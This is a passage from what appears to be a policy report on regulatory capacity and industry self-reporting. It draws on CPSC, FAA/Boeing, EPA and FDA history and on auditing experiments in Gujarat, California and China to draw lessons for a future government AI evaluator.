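GAO mostly blamed poor management, rather than a lack of money, for the CPSC's failure to use its strong powers. The agency had problems that more inspectors would not have solved. It had no written guidance for planning its compliance programmes and did not properly evaluate their results. Court orders also limited its checks on toys because its rules did not define the hazards well enough.

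#### Outsiders wrote the standards from the beginning

The 1972 Act also gave outsiders a leading role in writing standards. When the CPSC decided a product needed one, it had to publish a notice inviting anyone to submit an existing standard or offer to draft a new one. Unless it adopted an existing standard, it had to accept at least one competent offer. The outside group then normally had 150 days to produce a draft, and the CPSC generally could not write a competing version during that time. If the only group to offer was a maker or seller of the product, the CPSC could work on its own proposal at the same time.

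This was broader than handing the job to industry, because it was partly meant to involve consumers. The process was slow. GAO's *The Consumer Product Safety Commission Needs To Issue Safety Standards Faster* (1977) counted only three standards in the agency's first four years under the Act, for swimming pool slides, architectural glass and matchbooks. They took an average of 834 days, although the law allowed only 330. The three products accounted for less than 1 per cent of the consumer product injuries treated in hospital emergency rooms in 1976.

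Congress had given the CPSC about $157 million by the end of September 1977. GAO attributed the delays to weak injury data, a failure to set priorities and poor guidance for staff and outside drafters. The CPSC had told its monitors not to interfere with the outside drafters' work, even when some ran into trouble. The agency did not have to write the drafts itself, but it still needed people who could supervise the drafters and judge the results.

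#### The changes of 1981

In 1981 Congress required the Consumer Product Safety Commission to rely on a voluntary standard instead of issuing a compulsory one if the voluntary standard would adequately reduce a risk and firms were likely to comply with it. The commission's regulations set out this requirement.

The same political push also brought budget cuts. The Christian Science Monitor's *Consumer product panel gets a Senate reprieve* described a committee bill that would cut the CPSC's budget by 33 per cent, restrict some of its powers and require more voluntary approaches. The committee had just rejected the administration's request to abolish the agency. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1988) found that the agency's full-time staff fell from 814 in April 1981 to 502 in August 1987. Regional offices lost more than half their employees.

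A later GAO letter, *Information on CPSC* (1992), partly clarifies the order of events, although its account is not entirely consistent. In the summary, GAO listed the cuts in money and staff and said the agency "accordingly" gave priority to voluntary standards. But further on, GAO explained that the chairman had begun the move towards voluntary standards in the late 1970s, before the staff cuts.

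The earlier date suggests that policy came first. Inflation makes this less clear, because the CPSC's funding rose from $37 million in 1975 to $41.4 million in 1980 but lost 23 per cent of its purchasing power. Its authorised staff still grew from 890 to 978 over the same period, so a staff shortage does not explain the initial shift very well, though a tighter budget for research and testing may have contributed.

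The evidence that money mattered is stronger for direct checks on products. GAO reported that the cuts of the 1980s led the agency to postpone or drop work on many suspected hazards and close most of its area offices. The agency also collected less injury data and did fewer investigations and inspections. The underfunding explanation predicts this decline in the agency's own checks, but the preference for voluntary standards began before the cuts and then became law.

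#### More money and more outside testing

By 2007 the CPSC had only about 400 full-time employees (Claims Journal, 2007). Toy recalls that year alarmed the public, and Congress passed a major reform in 2008. The Congressional Research Service's *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008* described concern about the agency's reduced resources and weaknesses in its legal authority, and the reform addressed both.

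In The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection in the 21st Century* (2023), former acting chairman Robert Adler said the changes included higher civil penalties, authority for larger budgets and a requirement that third parties certify the safety of manufacturers' products. Annual spending rose from $59 million in 2007 to $82 million in 2009 and $162 million in 2023, according to OpenTheBooks. Public funding and private testing increased together because Congress wanted both.

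The 1981 rule remained in force after the budget increased. In 2012, GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* found that the agency still had to rely on voluntary standards when it judged them adequate and expected substantial compliance. Nobody routinely tracked whether firms complied, although people in the industry generally considered compliance high. The legal requirement explains the continued reliance on industry's standards better than the budget cuts do. If the cuts had been the main reason, the new money should have weakened that reliance.

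### The Atomic Energy Commission had money and a conflict of interest

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) did not lack money. When Congress created it in 1946, the agency took over the plants and laboratories of the Manhattan Project, which had built the first atomic bombs. Contractors ran most of these sites, but the AEC had access to far more scientific expertise than most regulators did. It also had great influence over its field. Congress barred the National Science Foundation (NSF) from supporting nuclear energy research unless the AEC agreed that the work would not harm national security.

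In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both promoting the industry and licensing its reactors. Critics thought that promoting the industry made the AEC too lenient in licensing it. During hearings on emergency cooling systems that began in 1972, some researchers in the AEC's own laboratories questioned whether its safety rules were strict enough. The agency had people who could check the industry's assumptions, but critics doubted that its leaders would act on the researchers' concerns.

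Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974 and gave licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, separating it from the promotion of nuclear energy. A larger budget would not have removed the AEC's conflict between promoting and regulating nuclear energy, and might have strengthened the side that built and promoted reactors. An AI evaluator could have a similar problem if its government also expects it to help domestic developers.

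### Congress closes its technology adviser

OTA gave Congress a source of technical advice that did not depend on companies or the agencies that regulated them. For example, two committee chairmen supported the request for its 1985 study of workplace safety, and OTA's staff wrote it with help from contractors and an advisory panel that included people from Ford, Monsanto, trade unions and universities.

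OSHA cited falling injury rates between 1980 and 1983 as a sign that its more cooperative approach to employers was working. The Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress an independent check on OSHA's account, concluded that the business slowdown was the most important cause, since injury rates normally fall when the economy contracts.

In 1995 a new Republican majority, which had promised to cut Congress's own spending, ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment. The office closed, although Congress never repealed the law that created it. The decision to end funding was political, since the office's budget of roughly $20 million a year was a tiny part of federal spending and Congress could have afforded to keep it.

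Congress then relied more on the Congressional Research Service, GAO and outside bodies such as the National Academies. After a long delay, GAO replaced some of the lost capacity. It began technology assessments in 2002 and created a larger science and technology team in 2019.

It is plausible that legislators depended more on companies in the meantime, but OTA's closure alone does not prove it. A stronger test would compare the evidence committees cited before and after 1995, including on subjects OTA had never covered.

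### Why rules may outlast budgets

Early budgets were a poor guide to later ones. NSF, NHTSA and OSHA all grew rapidly within about a decade of their founding. The CPSC comes closest to the trap that Huber and McCarty described. Its slow progress in the 1970s gave critics reason to doubt the agency, and its funding in 1990 was worth less than half its 1975 value. But Claims Journal attributed the staff cuts under Reagan to complaints from business leaders, who might have wanted a smaller agency even if it had worked well.

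Decisions about who does the work seem to have lasted longer. Congress can change an agency's annual appropriation without reconsidering what the agency does, but it has to pass a new law to change a rule on certification or voluntary standards. Meanwhile, companies and standards bodies invest in the existing system and gain an interest in keeping it. For AI, this suggests that a temporary shortage of money could have lasting effects if a government responds by writing a permanent role for developers into law.

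The six cases cannot show how often that happens. They are well-known agencies with good records, and a search starting with failed or forgotten agencies might find more that never recovered from a poor start. All six are also from one country, under one legislature. OSHA and the CPSC shrank under the same administration, so their experiences in the 1980s are not fully independent evidence.

The comparison also favours law as an explanation because a founding statute nearly always precedes the first appropriation. Legislators may write that statute expecting a small budget, which the dates would not show. Nobody can observe how the CPSC would have operated under the same law and political pressures if it had received the full $64 million in 1975.

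Only some of the work that these agencies left to outsiders resembled a developer's self-report. A carmaker's certificate is close, because the firm vouches for its own product. An industry standard sets a rule for many firms but does not show whether any one of them follows it. NSF's grants to universities did not involve a regulated company assessing itself.

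## Regulators that came to depend on industry testing or industry money

US makers of aircraft, chemicals and medicines produce most of the evidence the government uses to judge whether their products are safe. In this respect, they are more like AI developers than most of the outsiders in the founding-budget cases are. Official investigators have examined all three industries. A shortage of money partly explains why the government depends on the manufacturers, but how much varies from case to case.

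### How the FAA delegates its work

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the safety of aircraft. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) explains that a type certificate covers a design, a production certificate covers the factory, and each finished plane needs its own airworthiness certificate. Federal law lets the FAA delegate much of this work.

1. The manufacturer draws up certification plans, which set out how it will show that the design meets the regulations.
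2. The FAA decides which tasks to keep and which to delegate.
3. The manufacturer tests and analyses the design. On delegated tasks, some of its own employees act for the FAA and decide whether the results comply.
4. The FAA reviews the work of those employees, in theory concentrating on the riskiest parts, and issues the certificate.

According to *Statement of Daniel K. Elwell*, testimony by a senior FAA official, delegation dates from the 1920s, and Congress has kept expanding it since it created the FAA in 1958. For decades the FAA appointed individual engineers, some company employees and others independent consultants, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, which took four years to put fully into effect. Under ODA the FAA authorises a company, and an experienced company such as Boeing then chooses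 its own representatives with little FAA involvement.

The change also put Boeing managers and advisers between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly because the FAA wanted its specialists to field fewer queries, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). One engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that designees under the old system knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would have.

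The FAA intended to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and to keep new or safety-critical work for itself. On the 737 MAX, an updated version of a 1960s airliner, it delegated 28 of 87 tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it certified the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91.

### What Boeing knew about MCAS and the FAA did not

The 737 MAX had new flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the two sensors that measured the plane's angle to the oncoming air. False readings repeatedly activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 passengers and crew.

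The House Transportation Committee found several occasions when Boeing's representatives had relevant information that the FAA lacked. One of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and considered the result "catastrophic". Several representatives knew of this, but none told the FAA, because no rule required them to. In 2016 another representative asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing made minor adjustments and did not raise the question with the FAA.

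In a third episode, in 2013, a representative approved Boeing's plan to describe the MCAS software to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a "new function" might bring more certification work and pilot training. Boeing's lawyer later told the committee that staff had only agreed to keep using the name MCAS, but the committee pointed out that the record of the plan reserved that name for internal use.

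Some information did reach the government but was not passed on within it, a problem that a bigger testing budget would not have fixed. Boeing redesigned MCAS in March 2016 to give it more power over the plane, and did not tell the FAA office that supervised its delegated work. The FAA's test pilots knew because the redesign affected their flights. A third FAA office, unaware of the redesign, let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. In a timeline, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that this "varied understanding" reflected poor communication both between Boeing and the FAA and within the agency (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2020).

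The House report came from Democratic staff, and the committee's Republicans called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the findings of the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG) overlap with it on the main points. In a 2021 audit, DOT OIG concluded that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. The fault lay partly in that process, which gave too little guidance on fitting new technology into an old design.

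### Was the FAA short of money?

There is good evidence that the FAA was short of staff. Its Boeing office had about 45 employees, including 24 engineers, to supervise some 1,500 company representatives. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities that the FAA commissioned after the 737 MAX crashes, counted two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new to the work. The House Transportation Committee said explicitly that the FAA delegated so much of the 737 MAX's certification because too few of its own people were involved.

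The FAA's leadership defended itself with a similar argument. AP's *FAA Defends Its Reliance on Aircraft Makers to Certify Jets* (2019) reported Elwell's estimate that the agency would need 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year to do the work itself. That estimate covers all delegated work across the industry and came from an official under pressure to justify delegation, so it is a poor guide to the cost of keeping the tasks that mattered here. The joint review found that the FAA had at first kept responsibility for the safety documents on MCAS and later delegated it to Boeing. Keeping that work would have taken a few experienced engineers.

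Congress, meanwhile, wanted more delegation, and the FAA would have faced the same instructions even with more funding. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to work with industry on improving certification. The agency set up a committee co-chaired by an FAA manager and a Boeing employee, then expanded ODA on the committee's advice. In 2018, weeks before the Lion Air crash, Congress passed a law that Elias described as directing the agency to reduce delays, in part by making full use of its power to delegate.

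In 2017, unions representing FAA engineers and inspectors objected that a planned reorganisation would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60 per cent. They also said that the Boeing office focused on meeting the company's certification needs and put few resources into oversight. Unions have an interest in their members' jobs, but this complaint was about how managers used existing staff as well as about staff numbers.

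The House Transportation Committee found two cases in which senior FAA officials overruled the agency's own specialists and sided with Boeing, one over the 737 MAX's rudder cables and the other over lightning protection on the 787. When a contractor surveyed the FAA's safety staff in 2019 and 2020, 52 per cent of respondents said the agency devoted too few people and resources to safety. In the certification service, 56 per cent of respondents thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff replied, and the most dissatisfied may have been the most likely to respond.

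Weak penalties may have mattered too. In 2015 the FAA settled 13 enforcement investigations of Boeing for $12 million, with up to $24 million more due if the company broke the agreement. Boeing had made more than $80 billion in gross profit during the period when most of the violations occurred, so F in the simple audit model was tiny. The FAA could also ground aircraft or withhold a certificate, but those were drastic steps against a company that dominated US airliner production.

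Lack of specialist knowledge is harder to separate from lack of money, because delegation can itself erode an agency's knowledge. The joint review suggested that FAA engineers may not have been involved enough to understand the 737 MAX and judge whether it complied. If so, an agency that delegates to save staff time may gradually lose the ability to supervise the delegated work, and rebuilding that ability will take years even if funding later increases. An AI evaluator that stopped testing for a few years could lose the same ability.

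Delegation had also coincided with a strong safety record. US airlines had a single passenger fatality between 2010 and 2018, while manufacturers did most of the certification work on their own planes. The arrangement seems to have worked well for familiar technology and badly for a new feature whose importance Boeing played down. Staff shortages largely explain why the FAA supervised Boeing so lightly, but decades of policy better explain why Boeing was doing the certification work in the first place.

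### What changed after the crashes

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. According to a summary from Senator Cantwell's office, the FAA must now approve the company engineers who act as its representatives, and can remove them. It also may not delegate work on safety-critical features, such as flight controls, until it has verified the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Elias reported that the Act repealed two of the 2018 provisions that had pushed the FAA to delegate, and made it illegal to put undue pressure on the representatives. In Boeing's 2016 survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded had perceived such pressure.

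Congress kept delegation but changed its terms, with uneven results. The Republican-chaired Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure. The tests were held to return the 737 MAX to service, when the FAA was under intense scrutiny. In *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), DOT OIG found that the FAA's supervision of Boeing's factories was ineffective.

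The FAA has since compared Boeing's airworthiness checks with its own. It had taken over the final checks on all new 737 MAX planes in 2019 and on 787s in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA did the checks in alternate weeks, with similar findings, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026). In July 2026 the FAA gave the checks back to Boeing and said FAA inspectors could now spend more time looking for defects earlier in production.

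Comparing results is a sensible way to decide how far to trust a company's reports, but it has limits as a model for AI. Boeing presumably knew the FAA was doing this, and the checks establish only whether a finished plane matches an approved design. They would not reveal a flaw in the design, which was the problem with MCAS.

### Chemicals that nobody had to test

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had a different problem, because the evidence it needed often did not exist. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the EPA at least 90 days before it began to make or import a new chemical. According to *Chemical Regulation*, GAO's comparison of US, Canadian and European rules, the notice included the chemical's identity, expected volume, intended uses and likely exposure. The company also had to hand over any test data it had on health and environmental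 effects, but it did not have to run any tests.

A company that had never tested a chemical therefore had no unfavourable results to disclose. This gave companies the incentive Coglianese and Lazer described not to look for problems. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a separate report to Congress, found that companies generally did not test new chemicals voluntarily. It cited an EPA estimate that only about 15 per cent of notices included any health or safety test data.

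EPA staff filled the gap with predictions, using computer models and comparing each new chemical with known ones of similar structure. GAO warned that the models were not always accurate and that the comparison worked only where a suitably similar chemical existed. According to EPOnline's *Options Exist to Improve EPA's Ability To Manage Its Chemical Review Program* (2005), the EPA replied that the models were useful for screening, given how little test data it had. Chemical makers objected that they still had to be ready to supply data when a substance looked toxic and likely to persist and build up in living things.

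The law made it hard for the EPA to require more testing. To do so by regulation, it generally had to show first that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that people were exposed to large amounts of it, and it often struggled to show either without test data. The EPA could also restrict an individual chemical while it waited for information, and by 2005 it had taken some action to reduce the risks of about 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals companies had submitted. But if it did nothing within the review period, the company could go ahead.

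With a much larger budget, the EPA could have commissioned its own tests, but taxpayers would have paid for them instead of the companies that profited from the chemicals. Congress could have avoided that public expense by requiring companies to test. The shortage of data in 2005 resulted mainly from how Congress wrote the law.

#### More power, and then delays

In 2016 Congress amended the Act. The EPA must now decide on every new chemical before manufacture can start, and must impose restrictions if it lacks the information to judge the risk. It can also order tests more easily. But Congress still did not require a basic set of tests for every new chemical, so the reviews continue to rely heavily on predictions and company information.

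Congress also let the EPA charge more than the old law's cap of $2,500 per notice. The EPA raised the fee to $16,000 in 2018 and $37,000 in 2024, under a system meant to recover about a quarter of the relevant costs.

Staffing did not keep up with the new duties. In its 2023 report *Chemical Reviews*, GAO found that gaps in workforce planning had contributed to missed deadlines. Manufacturers later told GAO that they wanted more reviewers and a clearer process, according to Manufacturing Dive. One manufacturer was unsure what to submit because the EPA's guidance dated from June 1997. These companies had a reason to want a better-staffed regulator, because since 2016 a slow review has held a chemical up instead of letting it through.

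### Medicines: company data under strong control

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) depends on company data as heavily as the EPA does, but it has much more control over that data. Since 1962, companies have had to provide substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that a new drug works. The company designs, pays for and runs most of those studies, and the FDA rarely runs a trial itself.

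Before a company tests a new drug on people, it submits its laboratory and animal results and a trial plan to the FDA, which has 30 days to stop the trial from starting. After the trials, the company submits the results, usually including data on individual patients. FDA statisticians and doctors rerun important analyses instead of relying on the company's summary. Inspectors visit factories and some of the trial clinics, where they can compare patients' records with what the company reported. If the FDA is not satisfied, it can ask for another trial, and the company cannot sell the drug in the meantime.

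A drug application is thus a self-report in which the company has little choice about what to disclose. The FDA sees the plan for a trial in advance, so it knows that the trial exists and what the company set out to measure, and the company would struggle to hide a bad result. System cards usually offer no such assurance. A government evaluator would learn far more from the same reports, without running more tests itself, if it knew which tests a developer had planned and could examine the raw results.

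The FDA had less power over a drug once it was on sale. The agency approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. Congress did not give the FDA clear authority to order safety studies and label changes after approval until 2007.

#### User fees

By the late 1980s the FDA's reviews were slow, and both drug companies and people with AIDS were pressing it to move faster. The FDA relied on company data, but when it was short of reviewers, it left drugs waiting in a queue rather than approving them with little scrutiny.

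The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge drug companies for reviews. Companies accepted the fees on the understanding that the money would add to the FDA's appropriation, so Congress allowed the FDA to collect them only if public funding for reviews stayed above a set level. In return, the FDA committed to deadlines, at first 12 months for most applications and six for priority ones. A company pays when it applies, and the fee is the same whether or not the FDA approves the drug.

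In the mid-2020s, fees from the industries the FDA regulates covered a little under half of its budget and about two-thirds of its spending on human drugs. In fiscal year 2025, a company paid about $4.3 million to submit a drug application with clinical data.

GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002) found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose slightly, from 3.1 per cent of those approved in the eight years before the fees to 3.5 per cent in the eight years after, although the size of the change depended on the years compared. GAO also found that the FDA gave its other activities a smaller share of its money and staff to keep public spending on reviews above the required level.

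#### Do deadlines lead to worse decisions?

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that the FDA's drug-review deadlines caused approvals to bunch just before the due date. Compared with similar drugs approved at other times, drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

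Few drugs are withdrawn, so these estimates are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8, which is consistent with either a small or a very large effect. FDA staff replied in the same journal that the study had misclassified some approvals and that the agency's records did not support the study's conclusion. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected their data and stood by the main finding. In a larger analysis, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

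Even a solid association could have another explanation. Reviewers may decide easy cases early and difficult ones close to the deadline, and the difficult drugs would have caused more problems whenever the FDA approved them. The 2012 analysis included some evidence against this explanation from the FDA's advisory committees, suggesting that deadlines cut short the last stage of deliberation. But because nobody randomly assigned drugs to deadlines, the analysis could not rule the explanation out.

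Faster approval also helps patients. In a cost-benefit study published in 2008, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated that quicker access to new drugs under the fee programme saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn cost at most about 56,000 years of life. On those figures, the programme was worthwhile even if its deadlines caused some mistakes.

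The dispute is about the deadlines that came with the money. A taxpayer-funded agency with the same deadlines and fewer reviewers would probably have made more mistakes. But the deadlines were a condition of the fees. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry. If a renewal failed, the FDA would lose much of its drug-review staff, so companies have influence over how the agency works even though they cannot buy an individual approval.

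### What happens when the regulator runs out of time

All three regulators have been understaffed at some point. At the FDA, drug reviews were delayed. At the EPA before 2016, chemicals went on sale without a thorough review. The FAA delegated more of its decisions to Boeing. Who the shortage harmed seems to have depended on what the law let a company do while the regulator was busy. Where a developer may release a model without waiting for a public test, an AI evaluator is in roughly the EPA's old position, and officials with a small budget will tend to rely on whatever the developer has provided.

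A regulator's power to hold up products also affects whether industry supports funding it. Drug companies agreed to pay for more reviewers because slow reviews were costing them sales. AI developers have much less reason to support an evaluator whose delays don't hold up their sales. Giving an evaluator legal power may therefore help it get funding, whereas the usual assumption is that a government must fund an agency before trusting it with strong powers.

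A regulator's authority is of limited use without staff who can tell when to use it. The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, but the officials with that authority did not understand MCAS. The FDA's reviewers can find weaknesses in a company's trial because they have the data and the training to repeat the analysis. Repeating the analysis takes far fewer people than running the trials would, but it still requires a large, well-paid staff.

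The risk of leniency also depends on how industry money reaches the people who check its products. A drug company pays the FDA, which hires the reviewers and decides whether to promote them. Boeing paid its representatives directly, and its managers supervised them. Both arrangements create some risk, but a reviewer who rejects a drug does not report to the applicant's managers. The same distinction applies to auditors hired by AI developers.

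Fees would be harder to use in AI than in medicine. Many companies apply to the FDA each year, so it can offend any one of them without losing much income. An AI evaluator would depend on a handful of developers, and the largest might supply much of its income. A levy that did not depend on which models a company submitted, with a guaranteed minimum of public money, would reduce the risk that the evaluator would avoid offending them.

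Investigators wrote most of these reports after something had gone wrong, or because Congress suspected it had, so cases where dependence on industry led to harm are likely to be overrepresented. The reports are better evidence of how dependence leads to harm than of how often it does. None of them can show what the FAA would have delegated in 2016 if its Boeing office had had twice as many engineers.

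## What studies of inspections, audits and self-reporting measured

Field experiments compare firms that received more or better checking with similar firms that did not. They give better evidence of how a firm would behave under closer scrutiny than accident investigations, which can only describe what the firm did. Economists have run such experiments in pollution control and workplace safety, where they can measure whether firms improved. Their results suggest that extra checks help much less when the checker gains from a clean report or when firms know which days they will be checked.

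### Auditors paid by the factories they check

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an annual environmental audit. The state's High Court set up the scheme because inspections seemed to be failing. Each factory hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state pollution control board. Illinois's SB 315 creates a similar relationship in AI.

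Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the board's help. They randomly picked about half of all 473 plants subject to these private audits in two industrial regions and changed four things for those plants over two years.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not shop for a lenient one.
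2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900. Other plants paid their auditors about 24,000 rupees on average.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

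Near the end of the second year, the engineers also visited some of the other plants, where auditors did not expect anyone to check their work. The auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Of the auditors' readings, 73 per cent were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

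Some auditors probably never took the measurements. An honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, far more than the going rate.

The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the new terms rather than better auditors.

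The plants also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the comparison plants about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and most of it was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The board's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened to close the plant or cut off its power more than 70 per cent of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10 per cent of the time.

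The estimate for pollution is less reliable than the one for honesty because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty comparison plants. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They also introduced the first three changes together, so they could not measure each one's contribution. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect.

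Honest audits cost more than the old ones. The researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves, so the experiment did not show whether the board could have paid for it. They tentatively estimated the total cost at $1,300 per plant, including the plant's spending on pollution equipment, and the benefits at $7,300. If a government made the plants pay into the fund, it would need public money mainly to administer the fund and repeat some of the readings. This suggests that a poorly funded AI evaluator could improve developers' audits without doing them all itself.

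Even with a central fund, firms may have other ways to influence their auditors. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 conference paper, examined Chinese cities where private companies ran the air-pollution monitors. The cities did not choose these companies, but some gave them other contracts, and air pollution dropped noticeably around the time they signed. An AI auditor assigned and paid by the state might similarly hope for consulting work from the developer.

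### Why twice as many inspections did so little

The same researchers ran a second experiment in Gujarat at the same time, using the board's own inspectors (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). They increased inspections at a randomly chosen group of plants. Inspectors became more than twice as likely to visit these plants and to cite them for violations, but the plants complied only slightly more often.

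This experiment is close to a direct test of what happens when a regulator gets enough resources for its assigned work. Before it began, the board visited many plants less often than its rules required, and the extra visits brought the chosen plants up to the minimum. The added visits had little effect on pollution, whether or not a lack of money had caused the shortfall.

Duflo and colleagues blamed poor targeting. The experiment sent the extra inspectors to plants at random, so they found fewer extreme polluters. When the board chose where to go, it visited half of the plants less than once a year and those it expected to be the dirtiest up to ten times. In an earlier version of the paper, which drew on about 10,000 interactions between plants and the board, Duflo and colleagues estimated that an average inspection in the experimental group cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary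 one. In their simulations, inspections that the board targeted reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The experiment did not compare the two directly, so that figure depends on their model of how the board and the plants behave.

The two Gujarat experiments tested different changes. Improving auditors' incentives reduced pollution, while increasing the number of inspections barely did. In the simple audit model, the extra inspections raised the chance of detection, p, mostly at plants that had little to fear from being caught, because the board rarely imposed a heavy penalty, F, for a moderate violation. Honest audits raised p at every plant in the treatment group, including the few that were far over the limit and risked closure. Doubling the number of audits without changing auditors' incentives would mainly have given the board more false readings.

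The comparison imperfectly separates the effect of incentives from the effect of the amount of checking. The inspectors were public employees, while the auditors were private firms. The audit experiment also increased the amount of checking, because engineers repeated some of the readings.

The inspection results also suggest that the first cuts to a regulator's budget may do little damage, because managers who know which firms are worst can drop the least useful visits first. Deeper cuts would reach more important visits. Choosing which visits to drop requires good information, though, and Duflo and colleagues found that the board's knowledge of plants' pollution was poor. An AI evaluator has few developers to choose between, but it has to decide which dangers to test for, and it can easily choose wrongly if most of what it knows comes from system cards.

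### Random inspections that did help

Random inspections had a clearer benefit in California. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the state's safety regulator had randomly picked for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not picked. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, wages or sales.

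Two differences could explain why inspections worked better in California than in Gujarat. The Californian study compared inspection with no inspection, while many of the Gujarat plants already received visits. Safety problems may also be cheaper to fix. A manager can put a guard on a machine the same afternoon, but cleaning up a factory's wastewater can require new equipment. Neither study tested these explanations.

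The Californian estimate may understate the effect of the whole inspection programme. If the possibility of a random visit makes every employer more careful, uninspected workplaces improve too, and comparing the two groups misses that benefit. The estimate also doesn't show what would happen if the regulator lost a third of its inspectors, because employers might take some time to notice.

### Firms that promise to police themselves

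The EPA reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations, much as Kaplow and Shavell's theory recommends. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined under what conditions companies that had committed to such self-policing followed through. They used records from 1993 to 2003 on US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act.

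Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and also when the facilities had volunteered without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement backed by penalties.

Companies chose whether to make these promises, and regulators chose which facilities to monitor. Companies that volunteer may already be better run, and inspectors may pay more attention to sites where they expect results. Statistical controls can reduce these problems but not remove them, so this is weaker evidence of causation than the Gujarat experiments.

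The finding about threats complicates the simple audit model, in which a larger penalty always encourages honesty. A company that reports problems because it thinks it should may become more grudging when officials threaten it. The finding about surveillance fits the underfunding argument well. Frontier developers have made many voluntary safety commitments, and a government that cannot afford to monitor developers should expect them to keep fewer of these commitments, especially if they have broken some before.

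### What Chinese power plants reported and what a satellite measured

Self-reports are easiest to judge when someone else measures the same thing. From late 2013, China required thousands of firms to publish hourly pollution readings from automatic monitors in their chimneys. In July 2014, it tightened sulphur dioxide limits for existing coal-fired power plants. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared the plants' readings with NASA satellite measurements.

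The researchers collected reports from 256 plants in four provinces, which showed that sulphur dioxide fell by an average of about 14 per cent after the deadline. A satellite cannot easily separate one chimney from its neighbours, so the satellite comparison used only 35 plants, each with at least half of the generating capacity within 35 kilometres. The new limits were much stricter in heavily polluted and populous regions than elsewhere. The table gives the limits in milligrams per cubic metre and the researchers' estimates of the change after the deadline.

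| Region | Old limit | New limit | Change in plants' reports | Change in satellite data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
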